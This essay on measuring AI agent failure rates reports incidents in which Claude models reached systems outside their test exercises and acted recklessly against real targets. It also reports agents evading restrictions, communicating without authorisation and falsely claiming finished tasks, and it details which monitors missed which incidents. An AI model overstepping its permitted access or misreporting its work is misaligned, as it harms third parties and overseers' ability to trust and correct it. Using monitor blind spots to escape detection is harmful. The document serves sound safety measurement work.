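The rate also depends on which runs go into the denominator. The 141,006 are runs in which Claude could have had internet access, and it may have had access in far fewer. If the connection was open in 1,000 of them, the rate among those 1,000 was 0.6%, about 140 times higher than the original figure. Dividing the seven known runs by all 481 million transcripts gives about 1.5 per 100 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the original figure. But the first stage found no sign of internet access in 98% of those transcripts, so this failure probably wasn't possible in most of them.

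Anthropic's later tests suggest that failures were rare in the stored runs because the model rarely had an opportunity to commit them. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, and Claude Mythos 5, the model in the PyPI incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. If the model acted that way in 82% of such situations, meeting one in about every 19,000 runs would be enough to produce a rate of 4.3 per 100,000. Anthropic cautions that 82% is probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the software running the exercise actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. Still, the low rate in the stored runs gives little reassurance about a model that regularly meets such situations.

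The second search's main evidence for its own sensitivity is that it re-found all four known incidents. If it finds each incident independently with probability *s*, the chance of finding all four is *s*⁴. Setting that equal to 5% gives

s = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

so a sensitivity as low as 47% is compatible with the result. The last column below gives the chance that the search would then have missed two further incidents, if there were two.

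| Sensitivity | Chance of re-finding all four | Chance of missing two others |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 0.25% |
| 80% | 41% | 4% |
| 47% | 5% | 28% |

Two undiscovered incidents are unlikely if the search has 80% sensitivity, but quite possible if it has 47%. Re-finding four cases isn't enough to show which figure is closer to the truth.

That calculation is also too generous, because it treats the four incidents as a random sample of all the incidents. All four involved the same partner and the same misconfiguration, and each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, which would leave many signs of internet access for the first stage to find. If the same features made all four easy to find, finding them counts as one successful test of the search rather than four, and the lower limit falls from 47% to 5%.

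Anthropic also designed the search after studying the incidents. People who design a search this way will naturally choose signs that the known cases contain, so the search would find those cases again even if it were poor at finding others. Anthropic could have learned more by having people who had seen only two of the incidents design the search, then checking whether it found the other two. Reading a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage did not flag would test for misses more directly (a later section explains the method).

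Sensitivity also depends on how the searchers define the failure. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because the models had written that their targets were simulated. By September, it had re-run parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. It concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and it regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. A search for models that knowingly attacked a real company could have missed three of the four incidents, since only Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target as real and carried on. A search for access to systems outside the exercise doesn't require judging what the model believed.

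### Outside checks

An outside group can test the search only if it can choose its own records and methods. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives it access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. That wider access matters because the fourth incident was outside the first set of records that Anthropic searched.

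In March, before any of the incidents came to light, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR's main disagreement was over how well the tests could detect misaligned behaviour, which it questioned partly because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. By then, Anthropic had already stored the transcript of the January incident.

Two later METR publications on Anthropic cover matters other than the investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own August report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. The other publication, released in November, is about how Anthropic uses AI to develop its models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*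 distinguishes it from the investigation of the hacking incidents. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

METR also scanned its own evaluations. At the end of August, it reported in *Update on Security at METR* (2026) that the initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and it promised a more detailed account. To put an upper limit on how often such hacking occurred, a reader would need the number of runs with internet access, the share of those runs that the scan covered, and an estimate of how often the scan detects a break-in. Anthropic's figures give outsiders at least some basis for debating the first two.

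### Testing monitors on incidents already found

Once a search has found real failures, a team can replay them to see which of its monitors would have caught them. Anthropic replayed the first three incidents through several systems that hadn't been running during the exercises. The table shows two of these systems. One is the auto-mode classifier in Claude Code, which approves or blocks each action before it happens. The other is an offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards and looks mainly for sabotage but also for unusually reckless behaviour.

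| Incident | Auto-mode classifier | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Blocked 55% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Blocked 66% of actions | Flagged about 1% of actions |
| Internal research model | Blocked 7% of actions | Flagged the incident |

Anthropic concludes that the offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which it considers the most worrying. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and gave the same monitor only the prompts, commands and results, it flagged about half of that run's actions. The monitor did catch the internal model's incident, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm. Like the text searches discussed earlier, the monitor relied partly on the agent's own account.

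The auto-mode classifier missed a different incident. It would have blocked so few of the internal model's actions that Anthropic doubts it would reliably have prevented harm. Each system alone would have caught two of the three incidents, and together they would have caught all three. Three incidents are too few to show that the monitors generally miss different incidents. A later section explains how to use the overlap between detectors to estimate what both have missed.

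Two further systems would have caught all three incidents, but how they did so makes the result less impressive. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which are meant to stop people from using Claude for attacks, flagged the instructions for the exercise. When Anthropic scored only the model's actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use them in these evaluations because they flag so much. They would stop nearly every exercise, so their flags don't distinguish the exercises that go wrong from the rest.

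The other system is a set of live monitors that stop a run when a model tries to leave its test environment. Anthropic reports that they catch this behaviour reliably, but it built them after the first three incidents were discovered. The auto-mode classifier and the offline monitor were mainly for other purposes, so their results are probably a better guide to how a monitor will perform on the next unexpected failure.

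The percentages in the table are shares of actions, but a team usually needs to know how many runs a monitor would flag for review. Suppose a run containing an incident has 1,000 actions and the monitor flags 1% of them, or ten. If one flag is enough for a person to read the transcript, the monitor has caught the incident. But if harmless runs also average ten flags, there would be too many flagged transcripts to read, and the incident would not stand out. A replay therefore needs harmless runs as well as real incidents to show how useful a monitor would be.

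### Watching sessions as they happen

OpenAI continuously monitors its internal coding agents. In *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, published in March 2026, it reported that its monitoring covered more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, could see everything the agent had seen and done, including the agent's written reasoning. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The monitor had found agents trying to get round restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet, but it had raised no alerts at the highest severity level.

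OpenAI also said that it could not confidently measure the monitor's false-negative rate, the share of real failures that it misses. Without that rate, the absence of top-level alerts can't be converted into an upper limit on how often such failures happen, even with near-complete coverage. Suppose 10 million sessions produced no top-level alerts. If the monitor catches half of the most serious failures, the upper limit would be 6 failures in those sessions. If it catches 1%, the limit would be 300.

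The monitor flagged everything that employees had independently reported, along with problems they had not reported. This check has the same weakness as re-finding four known incidents. If employees had made 20 independent reports and the monitor had caught them all, its sensitivity to failures that employees notice would be at least 86% with 95% confidence, but the failures that matter most here are the ones employees wouldn't notice.

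OpenAI checks each session with several monitors, including some based on older models. This reduces the risk that a new model will fail to detect its own bad behaviour. But models from the same company are similar in many ways, so they may all miss the same failures, as two versions of Uber's guardrail could.

The uncovered 0.1% of traffic came mainly from custom or local setups. Engineers may build custom setups because their work is unusual, so failures could be concentrated there, as in the earlier example of unattended overnight sessions. If the failure rate in those setups were more than about 1,000 times the rate elsewhere, most failures would happen where the monitor doesn't run. The coverage figure also applies only to coding agents, so it doesn't measure how well OpenAI monitored its test environments.

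Someone also has to act on what monitors or colleagues detect. According to Casar, OpenAI acknowledged in its report on the Hugging Face break-in that an internal team noticed the agents communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but that nobody escalated it. Better detection would not have helped, because the team had already noticed the communication. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had seen anything similar, and whether anyone had collected network logs and been responsible for reading them.

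### The delay between a failure and its discovery

Continuous monitoring can shorten the time between a failure and its discovery from months to minutes. The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents happened in April and was discovered on 24 July, roughly three months later. The January incident was not discovered until August, at least six months after it happened.

During such a delay, the incident log is less complete for recent sessions than for older ones. Suppose people discover half of all failures within 60 days, half of the remainder within the next 60, and so on. After *t* days, the share they have discovered is

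1 − 0.5^(t/60)

which is 29% after 30 days and 88% after 180. If 500 sessions ran a month ago and nobody has yet found a failure in them, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 2%, compared with 0.7% for the same number of sessions from six months ago.

People discover some failures long after they happen, which makes new guardrails look more effective than they are. Suppose an agent caused 100 failures in a week six months ago and 100 in a week last month, and in between the team installed a guardrail that does nothing. The team now knows of about 88 failures from the earlier week and 29 from the later one, an apparent reduction of 67%. The team can make the comparison fair by counting only failures discovered within 30 days of happening, which gives 29 for each week.

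When a retrospective search finds failures, their discovery dates depend on when somebody looked. Anthropic found incidents in July and August, the earliest of which had happened in January. A chart of these incidents by discovery date would show a sudden outbreak that summer. A log therefore needs to record when each failure happened, when it was found, and what led to the discovery. If most discoveries came from one search, the quiet periods before it are weak evidence that few failures happened.

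Searching old records with a new monitor can also correct a before-and-after comparison. Suppose an agent caused 40 failures in each half of a year. In the first half, people noticed and logged 4 of them. In July the team installed a monitor that catches 30 out of 40, along with a guardrail that had no effect. The log contains 4 failures from before July and 30 from after, so the guardrail appears to have made things much worse. If the team runs the same monitor over the transcripts from January to June, it should find about 30 failures there too. The comparison will still be misleading if the older transcripts contain less detail, because the monitor would then detect fewer of the earlier failures.

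These searches are impossible once the records are gone. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, a search on 24 July could have reached back only to 25 April. The records of the January incident would have been lost, along with any evidence that the first search had missed it. A team that can't keep everything can keep full transcripts for the sessions with the most dangerous access, and choose a retention period longer than the delays it has already seen. Some delays may still be longer than any on record, because failures that nobody has discovered yet have no delay to measure.

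## Planting known failures to measure detection

A planted failure is a harmless instance of a failure that a team inserts to see whether anything blocks or detects it. The team knows how many failures it planted, whereas Anthropic could not tell how sensitive its transcript search was because nobody knew how many incidents the transcripts contained.

Suppose a team wants to know whether it would catch a coding agent deleting a database. It first defines the failure precisely enough for two people to agree on what counts, such as "removing a table that the user did not name". It then sets up decoy databases that contain nothing of value. Next, it inserts commands to delete them into ordinary sessions, at the point where the agent's own commands would reach the guardrail. The team should choose these sessions at random from all sessions, because planting failures only in sessions that someone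 is watching would not show whether it catches failures in those that run overnight.

The guardrail, the detector and the incident log each need a separate count. In this invented example, every session leaves a complete record.

| What the team plants | What it counts | Result | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 attempted deletions, with the guardrail on | Blocks | 16 | Stop rate (b), 80% |
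| 20 completed deletions | Flags from the detector | 18 | Sensitivity, 90% |
| The same 20 completed deletions | Entries in the incident log a week later | 12 | Recording probability (s), 60% |

The completed deletions have to bypass the guardrail, since a blocked deletion leaves no missing table for the detector to find. The detector flagged 18 of these deletions, but nobody logged six of those flags. A better detector wouldn't recover those six, because someone has to read the flags and log them.

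The team also has to check that each planted failure happened. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, inserted ten types of fault into five agent applications and compared each faulty run with a clean run of the same task. They counted a planted loop as valid only if the agent made at least three identical calls. One of their faults added 15 seconds to a message between agents, but the receiving agent's working time varied so much that the measured change ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower. If 3 of 20 planted deletions never ran and the detector flagged the other 17, its detection rate is 100%, but counting all 20 would give 85%.

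### Telling a broken guardrail from an idle one

Gutierrez Public Lab's loop guard had never fired in more than 470 sessions, so it may have been broken or had nothing to stop. The lab could find out by planting one loop, such as a script that requests the same harmless file listing fifty times. Suppose the guard is equally likely to be working or completely broken, and a working guard would stop this loop 95% of the time. If the guard fires, it isn't completely broken. If it doesn't fire, the chance that it works drops from 50% to about 5%. Running another 470 sessions wouldn't show which explanation is right unless the agent happened to loop in one of them.

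Reading the logs closely is a poor substitute for planting known failures. One of the faults that Zhang and colleagues planted made a guardrail approve requests it should have blocked. These approvals look like any others in the logs, and even the strongest model the study tested almost never identified the fault from the log of a single run. A tester who plants a forbidden request already knows it should be blocked, so a single approval shows that the guardrail failed.

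Blocking a planted failure shows only that the guardrail handles the form the team planted. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) describes a guard against "git reset --hard", a command that discards unsaved changes to code. The guard looked for "reset" directly after "git", so it missed the same command with a folder path in between. It would have stopped a planted command in the usual form without revealing this gap. He also replayed a task that had once led to the command, but no agent tried it in six runs, so the replay didn't test the guard either.

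### How precise the estimate is

Sensitivity is the number of planted failures found divided by the number planted, so 18 out of 20 gives 90%. With so few cases, the true figure could be quite different. If *x* is the share found, *k* is the number planted and *z* is 1.96, an approximate 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

[ x + z²/2k ± z × √( x(1 − x)/k + z²/4k² ) ] / (1 + z²/k)

For 18 out of 20, this becomes

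(0.996 ± 0.163) / 1.192

or 70% to 97%. The detector might therefore miss 3% of failures or 30% of them. Finding 180 out of 200 would narrow the interval to between 85% and 93%.

The formula assumes independent trials, so planting twenty copies of the same command provides little more evidence than planting one. The interval also covers only chance variation among failures like the planted ones. It doesn't account for real failures being harder to find, and planting more failures of the same kind won't correct that.

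### Error seeding

Software testers have used planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain, a method called error seeding. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) credits it to Mills, who proposed in 1972 that one member of a testing team plant errors for another to find. If the tester finds the same share of real errors as of planted ones, then

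real errors in total ≈ real errors found × errors planted ÷ planted errors found

A tester who finds 18 of 20 planted errors and 27 real ones would estimate 30 real errors in total (27 × 20 ÷ 18), leaving three undiscovered.

*Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) gives the same estimate, along with a confidence level for testers who keep going until they have found every planted error. If they plant 20 errors and find all of them but no real ones, they can be 20/21, or about 95%, confident that there are no real errors. This is because a single real error, if it were as easy to find as the planted ones, would be equally likely to turn up at any place in the order of 21 discoveries, so the chance of it turning up after all 20 planted errors is 1 in 21.

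Both calculations fail if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. If the tester who found 90% of the planted errors had found only 45% of the real ones, the 27 real errors found would come from a total of 60, leaving 33 undiscovered instead of three. The spreadsheet paper cites evidence that people tend to plant simpler errors than occur naturally. It suggests this may be why seeding has worked for estimating how many easy errors remain but not how many difficult ones do.

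### Real and planted errors in one repository

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's study tests this assumption directly, because the same auditors searched for real and planted errors in the same files. The files are his notes on his job search, language study and deadlines, along with some small Python scripts. Three AI agent tools edited them every day during the six-week study period in September and October 2026. He recorded 118 agent failures, and the largest group, 48, was stale documentation, meaning statements that no longer matched the files they described. Once a month, an AI agent with read-only access audits the documentation.

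To measure how much the audit finds, he copied the repository as it stood on 14 October, just before three sets of corrections. His answer key contained 47 stale statements that those corrections fixed. He then planted 20 errors, including wrong schedules, paths to files that didn't exist, wrong counts, outdated names and incorrect descriptions of what a script does. Git, the version-control system, would normally have shown which files he had edited, so he changed a setting to hide the edits. He ran the audit three times on each of three Claude models.

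| Model | Share of 47 real errors found | Share of 20 planted errors found | Real errors estimated by seeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 26% | 65% | 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 50% | 80% | 29 |
| Opus 5.5 | 41% | 83% | 23 |

The last column applies Mills's formula to each model's average. All three estimates are far below 47. An average Sonnet run found about 23 real errors, for which the formula gives an estimate of about six remaining, when there were at least 24.

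The difference depends partly on which kinds of error he planted. Across the nine runs, the audits found the wrong schedules in 27 of 27 checks and the outdated names in 25 of 27. An auditor can find these by comparing two files or looking at a list of files. The audits did much worse on incorrect descriptions of scripts (6 of 18) and on a changed deadline (3 of 9). Only 3 of the 20 planted errors were of these two kinds. If half had been, the average detection rate across models would have been about 59% instead of 76%, with the same auditors. A single sensitivity figure therefore means little unless the planted failures have the same mix of kinds as real ones.

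All nine runs missed the same 12 real errors. Seven contradicted another current file, three could be found only from the version history, and two could be found from either. The runs did worse with the history, together finding only 2 of the 5 errors that it alone could reveal, compared with 30 of the 37 that contradicted a current file.

Some errors must be much harder to find than others, because all nine runs missed 12 of the 47. If each model had found every real error with the same probability, independently in each run, the chance of all nine runs missing a given error would have been about 1%, and the expected number missed would have been less than one. Running the audit again therefore mostly finds the easy errors again. Three Sonnet runs together found 30 errors, about seven more than a single run.

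Even the 50% is probably too high, because the answer key favoured errors that a model could find. An earlier AI audit had found 22 of the 47. If an average Sonnet run found 18 of those 22, it found only about five of the other 25, or 21%. The nine runs also found nine real stale statements that weren't in the key, and statements that nobody has noticed aren't counted at all. This is one person's repository and he approved the key himself, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. The result still shows that a careful attempt to plant realistic errors can produce errors that are much too easy to find.

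### Threat images and rare targets

Airports plant failures every day using threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, bomb or knife to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer notices. At many airports in Europe, officers who find too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

Some of these images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 officers rate 600 images from an airport where officers found 88% of projected threats. The raters judged that 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Even if the airport's officers had spotted every unrealistic image, they would still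 have found about 82% of the realistic ones, so unrealistic images alone can't have inflated the detection rate by much.

Planting also changes how people search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that trained radiologists and security officers show this prevalence effect too. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that real threats occur in well under 1% of bags. Projecting threat images makes targets more common, which may improve an officer's search, so the score may not apply at a checkpoint that doesn't project them.

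Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that any such improvement is limited to the kind of target planted. Students looked for a rare letter T or O among similar shapes. The researchers added 50 trials that each contained a target and told the students where it was. When all the added trials contained the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter in the real trials but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often, which may explain this. If this applies to airports, projecting mostly guns would raise an officer's score without helping the officer find explosives.

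People who approve an agent's commands also face a long series of harmless items. Anthropic's planted-failure test with paid participants was large enough to estimate their overall stop rate at between about 12% and 16%. The drop in that rate over long sessions could come from tiredness, the prevalence effect, or both. Regularly planting decoy commands might keep a company's reviewers more alert, but Becker and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit would be largest for commands that resemble the decoys.

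### What planted failures show about AI monitors

A classifier that judges each action separately isn't affected by fatigue. In Anthropic's test, the company's classifier blocked the planted commands at a steady rate throughout the session, according to Hyrax, a site reporting on the test. Rare failures are still a problem for the person who checks its flags. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a monitor that flagged 84.7% of runs in which an attacker had hijacked the agent and 22.1% of other runs. If 2% of runs contain an attack, only about 7% of the monitor's flags are correct, and if 0.1% do, about one in 260 is. The person checking those flags is then looking for a rare target, like the officer at the X-ray machine. A test with only planted failures would measure the 84.7% detection rate but not the false flags, so it needs harmless sessions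 too, as a replay of real incidents does.

A language model that reads a long history might respond to rarity more the way people do. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) examined whether a model would treat a single failure after a long run of successes as something to explain. Averaged over all the ways the researchers asked, the model engaged less with failures as they became rarer. But the pattern changed with the wording of the request, so a team would have to test its own monitor with its own prompt.

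Several studies suggest that AI monitors also do worse on real failures than on planted ones, though none compares the two as directly as Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did. The classifier that missed 17% of 52 real cases of overstepping missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, according to a summary by gu-log (2026). The difference is too large to be chance, but attempts to leak data may be easier to recognise than overstepping instructions.

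In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built monitors that learn what healthy runs look like and flag runs that differ. The main monitor caught between 48% and 100% of planted loops, depending on the dataset. On failures that arose naturally, the monitors caught one of three fabricated results and ranked failed runs no higher than healthy ones. They also missed seven runs in which the agent silently stopped, though a simple check for an empty last step would have caught all seven. These counts are very small, but planting loops would not have revealed the silent stops.

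Real failures can also look convincing in ways that planted ones don't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claimed to have finished a task when they hadn't. Language model judges were poor at spotting these false claims. On one benchmark, the best judge gave a false claim a more suspicious score than a true one at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges seemed to rely on how confident the agent's closing message sounded. If a team plants an unfinished task but leaves out the confident closing message, it will probably overestimate how often its judge catches real failures.

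### Making the test harder to fool

Detectors can sometimes recognise a planted failure by the marks that planting leaves. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) altered records of real runs so that a step appeared to rely on an outdated version of a file. The edit left an inconsistency in the record, and a simple program that looked only for that inconsistency found every planted case. The researchers therefore refused to treat scores on those cases as evidence about detectors. Any team can run the same check with a crude program that looks for signs of planting and ignores the failure itself. If the program does well, a good score from the real detector could mean very little. Varying the wording, timing and position of the planted failures makes them harder to recognise as planted.

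A detector can also give the right answer without having found the failure. In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) planted faults in data systems and asked models to name the cause. Seven models were right 48% of the time on average. For about 18% of its correct answers, a typical model had looked at less than half of the files and tables linking the cause to the symptom. Some of those answers may have been guesses. Recording what the detector examined, as well as what it concluded, helps identify them.

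A more serious objection is that people plant only the failures they can imagine. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that passed all eleven of its planted-fault tests. A month of ordinary use then revealed ten real failures, all of which were present while the tests passed. Eight were in the system, and two were mistakes in an earlier version of the paper.

The usual reply is to base planted failures on real incidents. Kwok and colleagues took some of their cases from corrections in public code repositories, keeping a case only if the symptom appeared before the correction and disappeared after it. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), which tests a judge of AI reasoning, checked that its categories of error occurred in real reasoning before planting any. This helps, but past incidents are mostly failures that somebody managed to find. The best models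 for new planted failures are ones that the detector missed and someone else, such as a customer, discovered. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's case, the 12 statements that every audit missed would make a harder test than the 20 errors he invented.

Planted failures can also contaminate the log. Suppose an incident log contains 2 real deletions and 18 planted ones from 500 sessions. Anyone who counts all 20 will report a rate of 4% instead of 0.4%. The team needs a list of what it planted, but neither the agent nor the detector should be able to read it. Zhang and colleagues had their software write the type and location of each fault to a separate file, and they removed any trace of the labels from the records they gave to the models. If people review the flags, the team can wait until they have made their decisions before telling them which failures were planted, so that they don't dismiss a real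 deletion as a planted one.

The team should keep that list for at least as long as the logs. Otherwise, someone who searches the logs a year later will count the planted deletions as real ones that nobody reported. The team also needs the list if it trains a new detector on its logs, because a detector trained on the planted deletions will do too well when the team reuses them to test it.

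## Estimating the true rate from an imperfect detector

A team that has planted failures has an estimate of its detector's sensitivity. To turn the detector's flags into a true base rate, it also needs the specificity, the share of harmless sessions that the detector leaves unflagged. Call the flagged share of all sessions *q*. Some flags come from real failures and the rest are false alarms, so

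q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The same arithmetic made Uber's block rates hard to interpret. Once the team knows both error rates, it can solve for *p*:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

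If a detector flags 0.2% of sessions and has a sensitivity of 80%, the answer depends almost entirely on the specificity.

| Specificity | False alarms per 100,000 harmless sessions | Estimated true base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.25% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 0.125% |
| 99.8% | 200 | 0 |
| 99.7% | 300 | Below zero |

According to Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for disease surveys, a result below zero means the data don't fit the assumed sensitivity and specificity. An error in the sensitivity changes the estimate less. If the sensitivity were 60% instead of 80%, the estimate in the second row would rise from 0.125% to 0.17%.

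Few teams know their detector's specificity to a tenth of a percentage point. If people label 1,000 harmless sessions and the detector has flagged one of them, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate runs from almost zero to about 0.56%, a range that includes the false-alarm rate in every row of the table. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the combined uncertainty and uses it to decide how many labelled examples of each kind to collect. For the 99.9% row, the formula gives about 63 harmless sessions for every real failure. A team that spends its whole budget on planting failures is therefore measuring the miss rate, which is less important than the false-alarm rate.

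### Checking sessions that the detector passed

Reviewers can remove the false alarms by checking every flag. Suppose a detector flags 2,000 of 1,000,000 sessions and reviewers confirm 400 as failures. The other 1,600 flags are false alarms, about 0.16% of all harmless sessions. That percentage hardly changes however many failures the detector missed, so checking the flags establishes the specificity but leaves the sensitivity uncertain.

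People checked only sessions that the detector had flagged, so the sensitivity and specificity calculated from those checks are wrong. Sensitivity comes out at 100% because all 400 failures they found had been flagged. Specificity comes out at zero because the 1,600 harmless sessions they checked had been flagged too. This error is called verification bias. It is common in medicine, where doctors usually confirm a disease only in people with at least one positive test, as Walter points out in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*.

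Two-phase sampling can be used to estimate how many failures the detector misses. The detector screens every session, and people then check a sample that includes randomly chosen unflagged sessions. If reviewers check 3,000 of the 998,000 unflagged sessions and find no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate in unflagged sessions is about 0.1% by the rule of three, or about 1,000 missed failures. With that many missed, the 400 failures the detector found would be 400 out of 1,400, so its sensitivity may be as low as 29%.

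To show a sensitivity of at least 90%, the team has to show that the detector missed no more than about 44 failures. That takes about 67,000 checks that find no missed failures, or nearly three years of work for one person at five minutes per check. A detector with a sensitivity of exactly 90% would almost certainly fail this test, because 67,000 checks would find three of its 44 missed failures on average. A detector that finds 99% of failures would pass about three times in four.

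Reviewers miss failures too. If they recognise only 80% of the failures they read, finding none in 3,000 checks puts the upper limit on missed failures at about 1,250, rather than about 1,000.

Random checks are even less practical when failures are as rare as in Anthropic's transcript search. If the 472 million transcripts that the first stage did not flag contained four more incidents, people would have to read about 250 million of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

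### Checking the riskiest sessions more often

The team can avoid most of these checks if it can rule out some sessions without checking them. Suppose session tags show that in 948,000 of the 998,000 unflagged sessions, the agent had no credential that could delete anything. Any missed deletions must then be among the other 50,000, and the team needs about 3,400 checks instead of 67,000 to put an upper bound of 44 on their number.

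A risk score also helps, though a low score doesn't rule out a failure. Many detectors score each session and flag those above a threshold. The team can divide the unflagged sessions into groups, or strata, by score and check a larger share of sessions in the riskier groups. In this invented example, the detector has missed 100 failures.

| | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged sessions | 20,000 | 978,000 |
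| Missed failures (unknown to the team) | 95 | 5 |
| Share that people check | 1 in 10 | 1 in 300 |
| Sessions that people check | 2,000 | 3,260 |
| What each failure found counts as | 10 | 300 |

The last row contains the inverse-probability weights. A session with a 1 in 10 chance of being checked represents ten similar sessions, so each failure found there counts as ten. If reviewers find nine failures in the high-score group and none in the other, the estimate is 90 missed failures. Without the weights, nine failures in 5,260 checks would give an estimate of about 1,700 missed failures, because risky sessions are heavily overrepresented in the sample.

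With this design, the estimate has a standard error of about 50 failures. A simple random sample would need about 41,000 checks to match that. If the scores are poor, the design saves fewer checks, but the estimate stays unbiased. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which proposes such sampling for social platforms, attributes the lack of bias to a person making the final decision about each item.

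The low-score group still limits what the team can claim. The team checked only 3,260 of the group's 978,000 sessions, and in about 98% of such samples, reviewers will find none of its five failures. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 900 missed failures in the group. Stratifying by score gives a much better estimate for the same work, but it lowers the worst case only if the team has separate evidence that low-scoring sessions are safe, such as the missing credential. A low score from the detector under test is weaker evidence, because a failure the detector doesn't recognise will also get a low score.

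### Using two detectors

A second detector can help estimate how many failures the first one missed, without anyone having to check unflagged sessions. The method is called capture–recapture because biologists use it to count animals by catching some, marking them and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

Suppose detector A finds 60 real failures and detector B finds 20, with 12 in common. A found 12 of B's 20, which suggests that it finds 60% of all failures. If its 60 are 60% of the total, the total is 100:

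total ≈ 60 × 20 / 12 = 100

Together, the two detectors found 68 different failures, so they missed about 32. This estimate is rough because it depends on only 20 cases. The 95% interval for 12 out of 20 runs from 39% to 78%, so the total number of failures could be anywhere from 77 to about 155.

The calculation also assumes that A is no more likely to find a failure because B found it. This is often false, because some failures are conspicuous and others aren't. The same counts could come from 200 failures:

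| | Real number | A finds | B finds | Both find, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous failures | 40 | 36 | 12 | 10.8 |
| Quiet failures | 160 | 24 | 8 | 1.2 |
| All failures | 200 | 60 | 20 | 12 |

The formula gives 100 here too, half the true number. B finds mostly conspicuous failures, which A is good at finding, so they make A look better than it is. The team could get the right totals of 40 and 160 by applying the formula to each row, but to sort the failures into rows it would need to know what makes a failure conspicuous.

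The same bias would affect an estimate based on OpenAI's monitor and reports from OpenAI employees, all of which the monitor also caught. Detectors that cover different kinds of activity produce the opposite error. If one checks only shell commands and the other checks only calls to outside services, they will rarely find the same failure, and the estimated total will be too high.

Capture–recapture is most useful when the detectors work in unrelated ways, such as a language model that reads transcripts and a nightly comparison of the database with its backup. Even then, the estimate leaves out failures that neither detector can detect, because they don't affect the counts it is calculated from.

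### Many model judgements and a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference combines a language model's judgement of every session with human labels for a small random sample. The sample shows how far the model's average is off, and the method subtracts that error:

p ≈ model's rate overall − (model's rate in the sample − people's rate in the sample)

If the model flags 0.2% of a million sessions, and in a sample of 4,000 it flags 8 (0.2%) where people find 5 failures (0.125%), it overcounts by 0.075 percentage points in the sample. Subtracting this from the model's overall rate of 0.2% gives an estimate of 0.125%. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this method doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that it also has a smaller variance than that correction in large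 samples.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the model's judgements a weight λ:

p ≈ people's rate in the sample + λ × (model's rate overall − model's rate in the sample)

At λ = 0 the model has no influence, and at λ = 1 the result is the same as before. The team chooses λ to minimise the variance.

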